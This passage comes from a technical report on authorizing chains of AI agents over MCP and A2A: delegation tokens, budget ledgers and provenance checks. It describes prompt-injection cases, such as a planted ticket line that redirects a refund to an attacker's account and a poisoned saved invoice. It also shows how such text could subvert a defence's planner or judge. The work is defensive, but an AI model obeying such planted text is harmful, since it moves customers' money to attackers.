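| Link between approvals and paused A2A tasks | Not built |
| Permission tied to one task | An AGNTCY working group is specifying it |

AGNTCY lists final enforcement as one of the steps that work today, but without the permission object, the tool's server can only recheck the standing rules. AGNTCY illustrates the full design with an outage-repair scenario but reports no test of it.

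### Agent Cards with selective disclosure

Anyone can read a public card to learn what an agent can do, including attackers looking for a useful target. A2A already addresses this with the extended card, which can list more skills and is given only to authenticated callers. *SD Agent* (Nandakumar and Jennings, 2026) proposes a card that a registry signs once and the holder can then reveal in parts.

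For each part that the carrier may want to hide, such as the list of skills, the registry generates a salt, which is a random value, and computes a hash:

```
disclosure = BASE64URL([salt, "skills", the list of skills])
digest     = SHA-256(disclosure)
```

The signed card contains only the digest. To show the shop its skills, the carrier sends the disclosure with the card. The shop hashes the disclosure and compares the result with the digest. If they match, the shop knows that the registry signed this exact list.

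The card also contains the agent's public key. To prove that the card is its own, the agent signs a short statement for the shop with the matching private key. The statement covers the disclosures the agent sent, and the shop must reject the statement after five minutes. An ordinary A2A card signature doesn't prove this, because anyone can copy a signed card. The registry could apply different disclosure rules to the public, the company's own staff and partners.

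This specification has no reported implementation or test. Both authors work at Cisco. Their February 2026 draft expired on September 1. It uses the A2A 0.2.9 card format, so it would need revision to fit version 1.0.

The draft would also need some repairs. It computes the digest from the encoded disclosure but has the verifier hash the decoded one, so software that followed both instructions literally would reject valid cards. Its examples reuse one salt for every hidden part, although its security section calls for different salts. If the carrier revealed one part, the recipient would know the salt and could test guesses about the others, such as which company operates the agent.

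The privacy claim is harder to repair. Nandakumar and Jennings want to prevent recipients from recognizing the same agent in different settings, but every card openly shows the agent's name and an identifier that must stay the same when the registry issues a new card. Two shops could compare cards and see that they were dealing with the same agent. This may not matter to a public carrier, but it would matter to a company that used one agent for several confidential projects.

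Hiding a skill doesn't disable it, just as hiding a tool from a model doesn't. An attacker who guessed that the carrier's agent could redirect parcels could still ask it to, so the carrier would need the same check on its redirect tool whether or not the card listed the skill.

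## Passing limited authority along a chain of agents

The carrier can check a request to redirect a parcel only against the credential that comes with it. The request may have passed through several agents by then, and none of them should have received more authority than the agent before it.

Suppose the shop divides its work on returns between two agents. Ana's support agent reads the ticket and asks a logistics agent, which the shop also runs, to arrange the return. The logistics agent then asks the carrier's agent to book a pickup. Ana's authority could pass along this delegation chain as follows:

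| Holder | Permissions | Expires | Further handovers allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support agent | Read orders, issue refunds, book pickups | 11:00 | 2 |
| Logistics agent | Read orders, book pickups | 10:30 | 1 |
| Carrier's agent | Book pickups | 10:15 | 0 |

### What each handover must preserve

Let P(i) be the permissions of the i-th holder, t(i) the time they expire and d(i) the remaining depth, which is the number of further handovers allowed. Attenuation requires three things at every handover:

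```
P(i+1) ⊆ P(i)     no new permissions
t(i+1) ≤ t(i)     no later expiry
d(i+1) < d(i)     fewer handovers left
```

The limits carry through the whole chain, so the carrier's agent can't end up with a permission that the support agent lacked.

The rule sets only an upper limit. Every set is a subset of itself, so an agent could pass on all its permissions and still satisfy the first line. Least privilege requires each agent to receive only the permissions its part of the work needs, and somebody has to decide what those are.

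Surapani and colleagues point out that delegation can branch, with one agent handing work to several others at once. The rule then applies to each branch separately, which is a problem for budgets.

#### Forwarding the same token

The easiest way to pass on authority is to forward the token. The permissions and expiry time stay the same, so the first two lines still hold, but the logistics agent now has a refund permission it doesn't need. An ordinary access token also doesn't record how many times it has been forwarded. Each receiver can forward it again, which violates the third line.

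As when an MCP server forwards a token, the log would also show the wrong caller, here the support agent.

The damage is worse if the token leaves the shop. Any program at the carrier that can read the token could use it to issue refunds in Ana's name through the shop's refund server. The audience check would not prevent this, because the refund server is the token's intended audience.

An agent can avoid forwarding its token by asking an authorization server for a narrower one, or by using a kind of token that the holder can narrow without asking anyone.

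### Asking an authorization server for a narrower token

#### Token exchange and the actor field

Token exchange has been an internet standard since January 2020. The announcement, *The OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange specification is now RFC 8693*, lists Box, Microsoft, Red Hat and Salesforce among the companies that already used the pattern in production.

Suppose the support agent calls the logistics agent with a token that names Ana as the user and the support agent as the actor. The logistics agent needs to look up the order, so it sends this token to the shop's login system with a token of its own, and requests one for the order server. The new token might contain:

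```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.shop.example",
  "sub": "ana",
  "aud": "https://orders.shop.example/mcp",
  "scope": "orders:read",
  "exp": 1796466600,
  "act": {
    "sub": "logistics-agent",
    "act": {"sub": "support-agent"}
  }
}
```

The outer `act` field names the current actor, and the nested one names the agent before it. A longer chain has more levels, with the earliest actor innermost. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* describes this nesting as a "history trail".

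Under the standard, the order server must consider only the token's top-level fields and the current actor when deciding whether to allow the call. The earlier actors in that history are informational. To refuse requests that have passed through an untrusted agent, the shop could have its login system apply that rule before issuing the token. A token can also have a `may_act` field, which names a party that is allowed to act for the user.

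Token exchange allows attenuation but does not guarantee it. The logistics agent can request fewer scopes, but the standard doesn't require the new scopes to be a subset of the old ones or the new token to expire no later than the old one. The standard also has no field for remaining depth, so the login system has to enforce all three lines of the rule through its own policy.

The exchange also doesn't link the two tokens afterwards. If the shop revokes the token that the support agent passed on, the logistics agent's new token stays valid unless the shop has built a way to revoke both.

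*Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, a write-up posted to the OAuth mailing list, describes how an attacker with two genuine tokens could combine their nested `act` entries into a delegation chain that never happened. The entries aren't signed individually, but the authorization server normally signs the whole token, so an attacker can't simply edit a token. The attack seems to need an authorization server that copies entries from the tokens it receives without checking that they belong together. Servers must ignore earlier actors when deciding whether to allow access, so the main harm would be a false audit record.

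#### Transaction tokens

A company's internal systems may pass one request through many services. Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman (2026), in *Transaction Tokens*, propose a short-lived token that describes a single piece of work and stays with it. A central service issues the token when the request enters the company's systems. For the return, it might contain:

```json
{
  "aud": "shop.example",
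  "txn": "return-7f3c",
  "sub": "ana",
  "scope": "returns.arrange",
  "tctx": {"order_id": "1042", "max_refund_cents": 8000},
  "req_wl": "gateway.shop.example",
  "iat": 1796464800,
  "exp": 1796465100
}
```

`txn` identifies the transaction, and `req_wl` names the program that requested the token. `tctx` holds details that must not change along the way. If ordinary code supplied those details, the refund server could use them to tell the run in which Ana requested a refund from the one in which she wanted only a summary.

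The services then forward the token unmodified, but it permits little to begin with. If an agent needs a replacement token, the central service may narrow the permissions but must not expand them. The service must also refuse a request if it can't determine the scope of the token it received.

The draft is less strict about expiry times. A transaction token may outlive the token that the service issued it from, and a replacement may outlive the token it replaces. This breaks the second line of the attenuation rule. The overrun should be short, because these tokens are meant to last minutes or less, but repeated replacements could extend it. Tulshibagwale and colleagues advise limiting the number of replacements. The shop could avoid the problem by having its service copy the earlier token's expiry time to the new one.

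An attacker who steals a transaction token can reuse it until it expires. A service can prevent this by recording each `txn` value and rejecting repeats, but that is hard if several copies of the service run without a shared record.

*Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) adds token fields for the agent that started the transaction, the agent now acting and the number of agents so far. The central service updates the last two when it issues a replacement token. It can also record the lowest assurance level of any agent in the chain. If an unverified outside agent gets a trusted internal agent to make a request, the request still has the outside agent's low assurance level.

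In Raut's draft, `act` always names the original agent and a separate field names the current one, whereas in token exchange the outer `act` names the current agent. If the shop reused its token exchange code for tokens in Raut's format, its servers could apply the support agent's permissions to a call from the logistics agent.

#### Crossing to another company

Transaction tokens work only within one trust domain, a set of systems under the same security policy, and the carrier is outside the shop's. *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (Schwenkschuster, Kasselman et al., 2026) describes how to cross the boundary with the same pattern as ID-JAG. The logistics agent gets a signed grant from the shop's login system and trades it at the carrier's authorization server for an access token. If the carrier hands the pickup to a local courier firm, the carrier and the firm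 repeat the process. Each authorization server must already trust the signatures of the company before it in the chain.

This is the most mature of the newer proposals. A working-group summary at the IETF reports strong support and many implementations, including Keycloak 26.5.

#### Other drafts and their status

Several drafts try to make the record of earlier actors more reliable. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) defines six ways to record the chain, some of which disclose only part of it. *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a separate `delegation_chain` field that servers can verify cryptographically. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) aims to describe actors consistently across different kinds of tokens.

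Two other proposals are broader. Kumar (2026) uses token exchange to narrow authority and combines it with other OAuth protections for agents. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes the AI-Auth framework, which treats agents as workloads.

| Proposal | Latest known version | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Token exchange (Jones and colleagues) | January 2020 | Published standard |
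| Chaining across domains (Schwenkschuster and colleagues) | July 19, 2026 | In the queue for publication as of August |
| Transaction tokens (Tulshibagwale and colleagues) | July 30, 2026 | Working group agrees on the text; final approval still to come |
| AI-Auth (Kasselman and colleagues) | July 6, 2026 | Adopted by a working group; a successor draft replaced it in September |
| Narrowing through exchange (Kumar) | August 2026 | Draft, due to expire on March 3, 2027 |
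| Verifiable actor chains (Prasad and colleagues) | June 15, 2026 | Draft, due to expire on December 17 |
| Agent fields for transaction tokens (Raut) | May 22, 2026 | Individual draft, expiry date November 23 |
| Actor profile (McGuinness) | April 30, 2026 | Individual draft, expiry date November 1 |
| `delegation_chain` field (Liu and colleagues) | March 2026 | Draft, expiry date September 18 |

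The proposals overlap, and some will probably never become standards. The shop can safely build on token exchange now, but it would be wise to keep anything else behind its own login system, so that a change in a draft affects only one program.

### Tokens that the holder can narrow

#### Macaroons

A macaroon is a token to which any holder can add restrictions but from which nobody can remove them. Researchers introduced the design in 2014. It relies on HMAC, a function that computes a short code from a secret key and some text. Each restriction's code uses the previous code as its key:

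```
s0 = HMAC(root key, token ID)
s1 = HMAC(s0, "action = book_pickup")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "time < 10:15")
```

The logistics agent gives the carrier's agent the token ID, both restrictions and `s2`, but not `s0` or `s1`. The carrier's agent can add a third restriction by using `s2` as the key. It can't remove the time limit, because that requires `s1`, which it can't compute from `s2`. The server that receives the token has the root key, recomputes the codes and checks that every restriction holds.

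That root key is the main drawback. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) points out that anyone who can verify a macaroon can also forge one. This is acceptable if the shop's refund server issues and checks its own macaroons. But if the carrier had to check the shop's macaroons, it would need the shop's root key, and could then issue itself a token with any permissions.

A server can read a macaroon restriction such as "time < 10:15" and compare it with the clock, so Prakash's further claim that these restrictions are too simple for time limits and budgets seems too strong. However, macaroons lack a standard language for such conditions, so two companies would have to agree on what each restriction means.

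Google DeepMind's *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes tokens that build on macaroons. According to Prakash, the proposal applies macaroons' main idea to agents but includes no protocol or software.

#### Biscuit

Biscuit replaces the shared secret with public-key signatures. The issuer signs the first block of the token with a private key, and later holders append further blocks. A server can verify the whole token with the issuer's public key but can't use that key to create new tokens. The carrier could therefore check the shop's tokens without being able to forge them.

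Restrictions in a Biscuit token are written in Datalog, a small logic language, so every Biscuit library evaluates them the same way. Prakash considers Biscuit the best existing token format but notes that it covers only the token. It doesn't specify how to find an agent's public key or attach a token to an MCP or A2A request.

#### How the two approaches compare

| | Authorization server issues each token | Holder narrows the token |
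|---|---|---|
| Offline use | The agent must reach the server at every handover | The agent can delegate without contacting the issuer |
| Revocation | The server can refuse the next exchange, but issued tokens may last until they expire | Servers need a revocation list, or tokens must expire quickly |
| Trust between companies | Each authorization server must trust the one before it | The receiving server needs the issuer's public key, or its secret key for a macaroon, and a reason to trust the issuer |
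| Compatibility | Fits the OAuth logins that MCP and many A2A agents already use | Every server that checks the token needs new software |

Offline narrowing is most useful when an agent starts many short-lived helpers, since each one would otherwise require a request to the login system. The shop's chain has only two handovers, and a model call takes far longer than a token request. Token exchange is the better choice there, particularly because the shop can stop issuing tokens as soon as it suspects an agent. For the carrier, the choice probably depends on compatibility, since a Biscuit token is useless if the carrier's servers can't read it.

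### The Agent Identity Protocol

Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol (AIP), published in March 2026, extends Biscuit with the parts needed for agents. It has open-source implementations in Python and Rust.

AIP gives agents two kinds of identity. A long-lived agent has a name based on a web domain, such as `aip:web:shop.example/agents/support`, and publishes its public keys in an identity document on that domain. A helper that exists for a few minutes can use its public key as its name, so it needs no document.

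For a single call, AIP can use an ordinary signed JSON token. A chain of agents needs the Biscuit format.

#### Authority, delegation and completion

Suppose Ana asks her agent to arrange ten returns and allows up to 500 cents in pickup fees. For one of those returns, the finished token might look like this:

```
Block 0: authority, from the shop's system
  tools: read_order, book_pickup
  budget: 500 cents   max_depth: 2   expires: 10:30

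Block 1: delegation, support agent to logistics agent
  tools: read_order, book_pickup
  budget: 500 cents   context: "arrange ten returns"

Block 2: delegation, logistics agent to carrier's agent
  tools: book_pickup
  budget: 100 cents   context: "pickup for order 1042"

Block 3: completion, from the carrier's agent
  status: completed   cost: 90 cents
  result_hash: (hash of the booking)
```

The authority block sets the limits for the whole chain. `max_depth` is the number of delegation blocks allowed, so the carrier's agent can't add another. Each delegation block names the giver and the receiver, may narrow the permissions and must state a purpose. Verification fails if a block adds a tool, raises the budget or extends the expiry time.

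The completion block is optional and records what happened. By default, the agent that did the work writes it, so the signature shows who wrote the report, not whether it is true. If the shop refunds customers after pickup, it shouldn't issue a refund solely because the carrier's agent has written "completed". AIP lets the delegating agent or an outside party add a signed confirmation, but doesn't require one.

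In AIP's simplest policy format, which Prakash recommends as the default, the software generates four checks. For block 2 they would be:

```
check if tool($t), ["book_pickup"].contains($t);
check if budget($b), $b <= 100;
check if depth($d), $d <= 2;
check if time($t), $t <= 2026-12-05T10:15:00Z;
```

None of them restricts the order number, so the token would permit a pickup for any order. The stated purpose mentions order 1042, but that text is for auditors. The shop could add a condition on the order number with one of AIP's more expressive formats, if the carrier's server supplied the number for the check.

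#### Use with MCP and A2A

With MCP, the client sends the token in an `X-AIP-Token` HTTP header on every tool call. The server fetches the issuer's identity document, verifies the signatures and checks the requested tool against the token's policies. It returns HTTP 401 if the token is missing or invalid, and 403 if the token is valid but doesn't permit the call.

With A2A, an agent publishes its AIP identity in its Agent Card. The caller appends a delegation block and puts the token in the `aip_token` field of the task's metadata. The receiving agent can verify the chain and delegate further if the remaining depth allows.

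Neither MCP nor A2A requires servers to support these additions. A server that doesn't recognize the header or the field would probably ignore it and authorize the request using the caller's ordinary credential, which may permit more than the AIP token does. The shop should therefore confirm that the carrier enforces AIP tokens before relying on their limits. Prakash presents AIP as a complement to OAuth, with OAuth authenticating the connection and AIP authenticating the chain of delegation.

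#### Speed and size

Calling a test MCP server over HTTP took 0.30 milliseconds without authentication. AIP's single-call format added 0.22 milliseconds, and the Biscuit format added 0.18. Each delegation added 340 to 380 bytes to the token, so a token with five delegations stayed under 2.5 kilobytes, small enough to fit easily in an HTTP header.

In another test, one agent passed a task to a second, and both used Gemini 2.5 Flash. AIP took 2.35 milliseconds out of about 2.7 seconds. That is an average of only ten runs, but AIP's share of the time is so small that more runs would hardly change the conclusion.

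All the tests ran on one computer, so they don't include the time to fetch an identity document from another company. Fetching it could easily take longer than the cryptography, although a server could keep a copy for later calls. The tests also used no authentication as the baseline, and Prakash names a comparison with OAuth as future work.

#### The 600 attacks

Prakash tried six attacks 100 times each, and AIP rejected all 600 attempts. The same attacks on ordinary signed tokens (JWTs) gave a mixed result:

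| Attack | AIP | Ordinary signed token |
|---|---|---|
| Call a tool outside the permitted ones | Rejected | Rejected |
| Use an expired token | Rejected | Rejected |
| Use a token signed with the wrong key | Rejected | Rejected |
| Alter a character in the token | Rejected | Rejected |
| Delegate a second time when the limit is one | Rejected | Accepted |
| Delegate without stating a purpose | Rejected | Accepted |

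Of the systems tested, only AIP defines the rules that the last two attacks break. An ordinary signed token has no depth limit or purpose field, so there was no rule to enforce. The depth limit is useful because it stops authority from spreading through an ever longer chain. Requiring a purpose protects less, because an attacker can enter a plausible one, such as "customer return".

The 600 attempts are also better understood as six passed tests. The checks follow fixed rules, so repeating one attack 100 times mostly confirms that the code gives the same answer each time. In a separate test, AIP rejected all 100 attempts to extend a token's permissions, budget or expiry time.

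#### What AIP leaves open

A stolen AIP token works until it expires. AIP relies on encrypted connections and other measures outside the token to prevent such misuse. If an attacker copied the carrier's token at 10:05, the attacker could use it to book more pickups until 10:15. Prakash recommends token lifetimes under an hour instead of revocation. An identity document can point to a revocation list, but neither implementation enforces it.

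The protection for identity documents is weaker than Prakash suggests. Each document has a signature meant to expose a forgery even if an attacker takes over the website. But the document also contains the key for checking the signature, so the signature helps only if the server already knows the genuine key, as with signed Agent Cards.

It is also unclear how a server confirms who wrote each delegation block. In Prakash's walkthrough, the server fetches only the public key of the system that created the authority block. It would also need the support agent's key to confirm that the support agent signed block 1.

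#### Claims about the alternatives

Prakash compares AIP with ten other approaches on seven properties and finds that none of the others has more than four. But Prakash chose the properties, and some of the comparisons are flawed.

Prakash writes that OAuth token exchange produces a new token "with no record of the original authorization chain". This is true when the client sends only the user's token. The result is impersonation, and the new token identifies Ana but none of the agents. If the client also sends an actor token, the authorization server can record the chain in nested `act` fields. A fairer criticism is that this record is optional and names each agent without showing what permissions it had, whereas AIP's blocks show both.

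Other comparisons are out of date. Prakash states that transaction tokens for agents have no rules for narrowing permissions, but the current base draft lets the issuing service narrow the permissions in a replacement token and forbids it from expanding them. Prakash also criticizes AI-Auth because its authorization section read "TODO Security", but Kasselman and colleagues had added a section on agent authorization by July. One of the alternatives, the IETF's *Agent Authorization Profile (AAP) for OAuth 2.0*, has since expired without becoming a standard.

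Unlike the OAuth proposals, AIP offers a working way to narrow a token offline and verify the result with a public key. But it is the work of one researcher, Prakash, who has not tested it between companies or with real users.

### Ten valid tokens that exceed the budget

The logistics agent holds a token with a budget of 500 cents and has ten returns to arrange. It creates a separate sub-token for each pickup, with a budget of 100 cents:

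```
Each sub-token:        100 ≤ 500           valid
All ten together:      10 × 100 = 1,000    twice the budget
```

Every sub-token satisfies the attenuation rule, because its limit of 100 cents is below Ana's limit of 500. Each server receives the authority block and its own branch, but not the other nine. If each pickup costs 100 cents, the shop pays 1,000 cents when Ana allowed only 500, even though every agent followed the rules and every signature is valid.

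This happens because the budget in an AIP token is a ceiling that doesn't fall as agents spend. When a call arrives, the server checks that the declared budget isn't negative, but it doesn't track spending. The total could exceed 1,000 cents, because an agent could use one sub-token for several charges before the sub-token expired. Prakash states that total spending has to be limited in the surrounding software.

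Permissions such as "read orders" don't have this problem, because ten agents that may read orders can still only read orders. Amounts add up. For a budget, the rule would have to compare the parent with all its branches together:

```
b(1) + b(2) + ... + b(n) ≤ b(parent)
```

The logistics agent could follow this rule by giving each sub-token a 50-cent limit. But the carrier's server has access to only one branch, so it couldn't verify that the agent had done so. Fixed shares also waste budget, since a 60-cent pickup would fail even if the other nine had cost almost nothing.

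A shared ledger solves both problems. The shop would store one balance for the original token, starting at 500 cents. Before each pickup, the software would reserve the maximum fee in a single database transaction. Afterward, it would return whatever the carrier didn't charge to the balance. If all ten requests arrived at once and each pickup cost 100 cents, five would go through and the other five would fail.

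With token exchange, the shop's login system could keep this ledger, since it handles every request for a narrower token. It would also have to limit each token to one charge or count charges as they occur. The token exchange standard doesn't require the login system to keep a ledger, and Kumar's draft leaves budget ledgers to separate specifications.

With AIP, the shop could put the ledger in the gateway that sends requests to the carrier. The logistics agent would then need the gateway's approval for every pickup, so it could no longer delegate spending offline. For ten pickups a day, that is a minor drawback. An agent that started thousands of helpers might instead reserve money in larger blocks, though some of it would sit unused.

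## Recording where instructions and data came from

A ledger keeps spending within Ana's budget, and tokens can record who passed authority to whom, but neither records which text led an agent to request a payment. That information is part of provenance, the record of where the data or instructions behind an action came from.

Suppose the shop starts allowing refunds to a replacement account when a customer has closed the one they paid from. Customers confirm these accounts in advance, and the agent can read them from the customer database with a tool called `look_up_account`. Ana writes, "Refund 80 dollars on order 1042 to the customer's new account." A planted line in the ticket gives the attacker's account as the new one, and the agent copies it into the refund call:

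```
Authority:   Ana → support agent → refund server   (valid at every step)

order_id     1042      from Ana's request
amount       80        from Ana's request
destination  ACC-666   from the ticket
```

The theft is visible only in the last line, because every credential is genuine, the amount is within Ana's limit, and she did ask for a refund on this order.

Surapani and colleagues describe these as two graphs. The delegation graph shows how much authority the agent has, and the provenance graph shows whether the text that prompted an action is a valid basis for using that authority. An authorization decision needs both. The ticket system is in both graphs because the agent needs permission to read it and it is a source of untrusted text.

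The shop could protect this argument more simply by having the refund server look up the replacement account itself, so that the model never supplies one. Provenance matters more for values that no database holds, such as a pickup address the customer has just written in the ticket.

### What MCP and A2A carry

An MCP request can include metadata like this:

```json
"_meta": {
  "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
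  "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": {"name": "support-agent", "version": "3.2"},
  "traceparent": "00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-00f067aa0ba902b7-01"
}
```

In `traceparent`, the long second part is the shared trace ID, and the third part identifies the step that made the call. The `tracestate` field holds data for monitoring products, and `baggage` holds any labels the application passes along. The announcement of the July release candidate (Model Context Protocol, 2026) describes how a trace can follow a tool call from the host through the server to whatever the server calls next. Monitoring software can then show all the steps as one tree.

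For Ana's refund, the tree would show `read_ticket`, `look_up_account` and `issue_refund`. It would look the same whether the agent took the account from the database or the ticket. The sender also writes the trace fields itself.

A2A carries messages, tasks and artifacts. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, a message consists of parts that hold text, raw bytes, a URL or structured data, and a task keeps a history. The history can show that the carrier's agent quoted a 15-dollar surcharge, but not whether the figure came from the carrier's price list or from planted text, and A2A doesn't require the carrier to disclose the source.

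#### No standard field for signed results or trust labels

Neither MCP nor A2A has a standard field for a signed result. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for A2A's data types, defines signatures for the Agent Card, but A2A has no equivalent for messages or artifacts. The closest equivalent for MCP results is `serverInfo`, which is unverified. *MCPS* (Sharif, 2026), an Internet-Draft from August that is not part of MCP, proposes signing each MCP message in an envelope around the existing format.

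Trust labels are also missing. The closest thing in MCP is `openWorldHint`, which lets a server declare that a tool deals with outside parties. In a March post on tool annotations, Model Context Protocol (2026) advises clients to treat anything from such a tool as possibly untrusted. But the hint describes the tool, not a particular result, so a client can't use it to separate the order number in a ticket from the customer's message. A client must also ignore the hint's assurances unless it trusts the server.

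GitHub and OpenAI staff have drafted annotations for trust and sensitivity, based on problems they had running MCP in production. Their draft was one of five proposals open in March, none of which is among the changes in the July version. The group working on annotations is also considering whether to attach them to individual tool results.

For handovers between agents, *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (2026) proposes an envelope that lists what the sender claims about its work, the evidence and anything unresolved. Two companies could put such an envelope, or a signature, in A2A's metadata today, but they would have to agree on its meaning themselves.

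### AuthGraph: comparing permitted and actual sources

*Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (Wang, Li and Tian, May 2026) describes AuthGraph, a defence that compares where each argument should come from with where it actually came from. For Ana's refund, it would work as follows.

First, a planner, which is a language model, reads Ana's request and the tool catalogue. It reads no tickets or other tool results, so planted text can't influence it. It lists the expected calls and the permitted source of each important argument:

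```json
{"expected_tool": "issue_refund",
 "param_policies": {
   "order_id":    {"allowed_source": "user_prompt"},
   "amount":      {"allowed_source": "user_prompt"},
   "destination": {"allowed_source": "observation_direct",
                   "source_tools": ["look_up_account"]}}}
```

`observation_direct` means the agent must copy the value from a tool result. A separate category covers values the agent works out from a result, such as a summary or a total, and `any` removes the restriction.

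A second model then builds a graph of what the agent did. It reads the whole run, including the planted text, and links each argument to the request or tool result it appears to come from. The attacker may fool this model too, which is an accepted risk of the design.

A checker goes through the agent's calls in order. If no planned steps remain and the agent calls a tool the plan never authorized, a hard-coded rule blocks the call. For other unexpected calls, a model decides whether the call is a harmless addition, such as checking today's date. The checker then examines the arguments. It searches the results of `look_up_account` for `ACC-666` and doesn't find it, even though the number is in the ticket.

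The second graph contributes less than the name "dual-graph" suggests, because the checker takes only the list of calls and arguments from it. To find a value's source, the checker searches the original tool results, since the graph may contain the attacker's false account. This partly answers the objection in *APEX* (2026) that such graphs depend on a model that has read the injection. But LangGraph already keeps tool calls and results as structured messages, so the shop could make the same comparison without building the second graph.

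#### Results and cost

Each cell below gives the figure without a defence, then the figure with AuthGraph. AgentDyn is a benchmark of open-ended tasks, in which the next step often depends on what the agent finds.

| Benchmark and model | Successful attacks | Tasks completed with no attack |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 40% → 1% | 79% → 76% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o-mini | 17% → 1% | 73% → 69% |
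| AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 39% → 2% | 53% → 51% |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o-mini | 52% → 2% | 50% → 37% |

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Progent did almost as well, with 2% of attacks successful and the same 76% of tasks completed. The two differ more on AgentDyn, where Progent completed only 7% of tasks. CaMeL, an earlier defence that fixes its plan in advance and tracks data through it, stopped every attack there but completed no tasks.

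Checking sources provides much of the protection. When Wang and colleagues removed AuthGraph's argument check but kept the checks on tool names, 18% of attacks on AgentDojo succeeded.

AuthGraph raised the average time per task from 5.3 to 9.9 seconds and roughly quadrupled the number of tokens used, the units of text that model providers charge for. CaMeL took 49 seconds. These tests all used old models, so the benefit may be smaller for an agent with a current one.

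#### Values without an exact match

Many legitimate values don't appear word for word in their source. For example, an agent might turn "the day after tomorrow's meeting" into a date. So if code finds no exact match, AuthGraph asks a model to judge the value.

The published prompt for that judge is very lenient. It shows the judge only the results of the permitted source tools. The judge must accept a value unless it can quote, from those results, a planted instruction to use that value. The prompt explicitly rules out "I cannot trace this value" as a reason to reject.

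If the judge followed this literally, it would let the attacker's account through. The planted line is in the ticket, but the judge receives only the `look_up_account` results, which contain no instruction to quote. The example that Wang and colleagues use to explain AuthGraph has the same problem. In it, an attacker plants a false flight code in a hotel listing, and they count the attack as detected because the code doesn't match anything in the flight search. But their prompt would have the judge approve the code. The benchmark results are good despite this, perhaps because the judge doesn't always follow the prompt or because other checks catch the attack.

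For account numbers, order numbers and addresses, the shop's code should compare the complete value with the right field in the right result and deny the call if they differ. Searching for the text alone could find "80" inside "1080". *Agent-Sentry* (2026) is stricter and treats any value with an unknown source as hostile.

AuthGraph also skips an argument if the planner wrote no rule for it, so it doesn't fail closed. Comparing sources wouldn't help if the attacker had changed the customer database itself, because the false account would then come from the expected source.

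#### Plans revised after reading the ticket

If Ana writes only "deal with this ticket", the planner can't predict which calls the agent will need. It can mark `read_ticket` as a point for replanning and list the tools that the new plan may use, such as `look_up_account` and `issue_refund`. Once the agent has read the ticket, the planner reads it too and writes the remaining steps.

Code checks that the new plan uses only the listed tools, but it doesn't check the new rules about sources. The prompt also allows the planner to name the result that triggered the replanning as a source. A planted instruction could therefore lead the planner to write a rule that the refund account should come from the ticket. The checker would find no discrepancy, because the agent's use of the attacker's account would match the plan. To prevent this, the shop would have to write the source rule for `destination`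 itself and not let the planner change it.

Wang and colleagues exclude cases in which the user tells the agent to act on content that an attacker has tampered with, because they attribute the harm to the user's decision to trust the source. About 40% of the AgentDyn tasks included requests to act on content, and in a sample of 60, the team left two resulting failures out of its figures. The exclusion matters because two in 60 is about 3%, which is more than the 2% attack success rate the team reports for AgentDyn.

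The reasoning has some merit, since a checker that uses only tool names and source types can't distinguish a genuine address in a file from a planted one. But when Ana writes "deal with this ticket", she surely doesn't mean to let a stranger choose the refund account, and support staff will write requests like hers all day.

### Labels that follow data

Information-flow control is an older approach from computer security that attaches labels to data and carries them through every step. An integrity label records how far the system trusts a value, and a confidentiality label records who may receive it. When a program combines values, the result gets the lowest integrity and the highest confidentiality of its inputs, so a summary of an untrusted ticket is also untrusted. The label stays with a value even when the model paraphrases it, whereas AuthGraph has to find the value again in the original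 text.

*SPA*, published in August (Girrens and Wang, 2026), applies such labels to agents that keep information between requests. In its example, which is close to Ana's, an agent saves an invoice on Monday that contains an attacker's payment account. On Tuesday, the user asks the agent to pay the invoice. The agent follows the user's plan exactly and pays the wrong account, so the attacker doesn't need to give it any instructions.

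SPA handles each request in three stages:

1. A planner writes the complete plan before any tool runs. It never receives tool results or the contents of saved data, only descriptions of them.
2. Code works out the labels for every step and rejects the whole plan if one of them breaks a rule.
3. Code carries out the plan exactly as written. A separate model can extract information from a ticket, but it has no tools, and its output keeps the ticket's labels.

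If the shop requires trusted arguments for refunds, the labels for the account would be:

| How the plan gets the account | Label | Refund |
|---|---|---|
| `look_up_account`, with the order number from Ana's request | Trusted | Allowed |
| Extracted from the ticket | Untrusted | Rejected |
| `look_up_account`, with an order number from the ticket | Untrusted | Rejected |

The last row follows from the rule for combining labels. Whoever chooses the order number also chooses whose account the tool returns, so the result can't be more trustworthy than the number. SPA treats decisions the same way. If the plan is to pay a refund only when the ticket reports damage, the payment depends on untrusted text, and SPA rejects it even if all its arguments came from Ana.

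#### What the labels cost

Girrens and Wang tested SPA on AgentDojo with GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, and 949 attack runs.

| | Successful attacks | Tasks completed with no attack |
|---|---|---|
| Planning first, no labels | 0.4% | 53.0% |
| Planning first, with labels | 0.0% | 29.0% |

Planning before reading had already stopped nearly all the attacks. The labels stopped the last four, all in banking tasks, but reduced task completion by 24 percentage points. The label check rejected the plan in about 53% of runs. When the team split the tasks into several requests, the labels lowered completion from 62.5% to 35.3% and successful attacks only from 0.3% to 0.2%.

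The test doesn't show the labels at their best, which helps explain why they look like a poor trade-off. The attacks mostly plant instructions, which a planner that never reads tool results ignores anyway. Labels should help most when saved data becomes dangerous later, as in the invoice example, but Girrens and Wang acknowledge that the benchmark barely tests this.

The shop could not use SPA as it stands, because support work mostly means acting on what customers write. It would need endorsement, a specific check that raises a value's label. For example, the shop could check a refund account against the customer database, and Ana could confirm a pickup address. Girrens and Wang suggest endorsement and separate labels for each field as future work.

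#### Labels that spread too far

SPA can keep labels separate because its plan shows which values each step uses. An ordinary LangGraph agent puts everything in one context. Once the ticket is in that context, any later output might depend on it, so a cautious system would label all later output untrusted, a problem called label creep.

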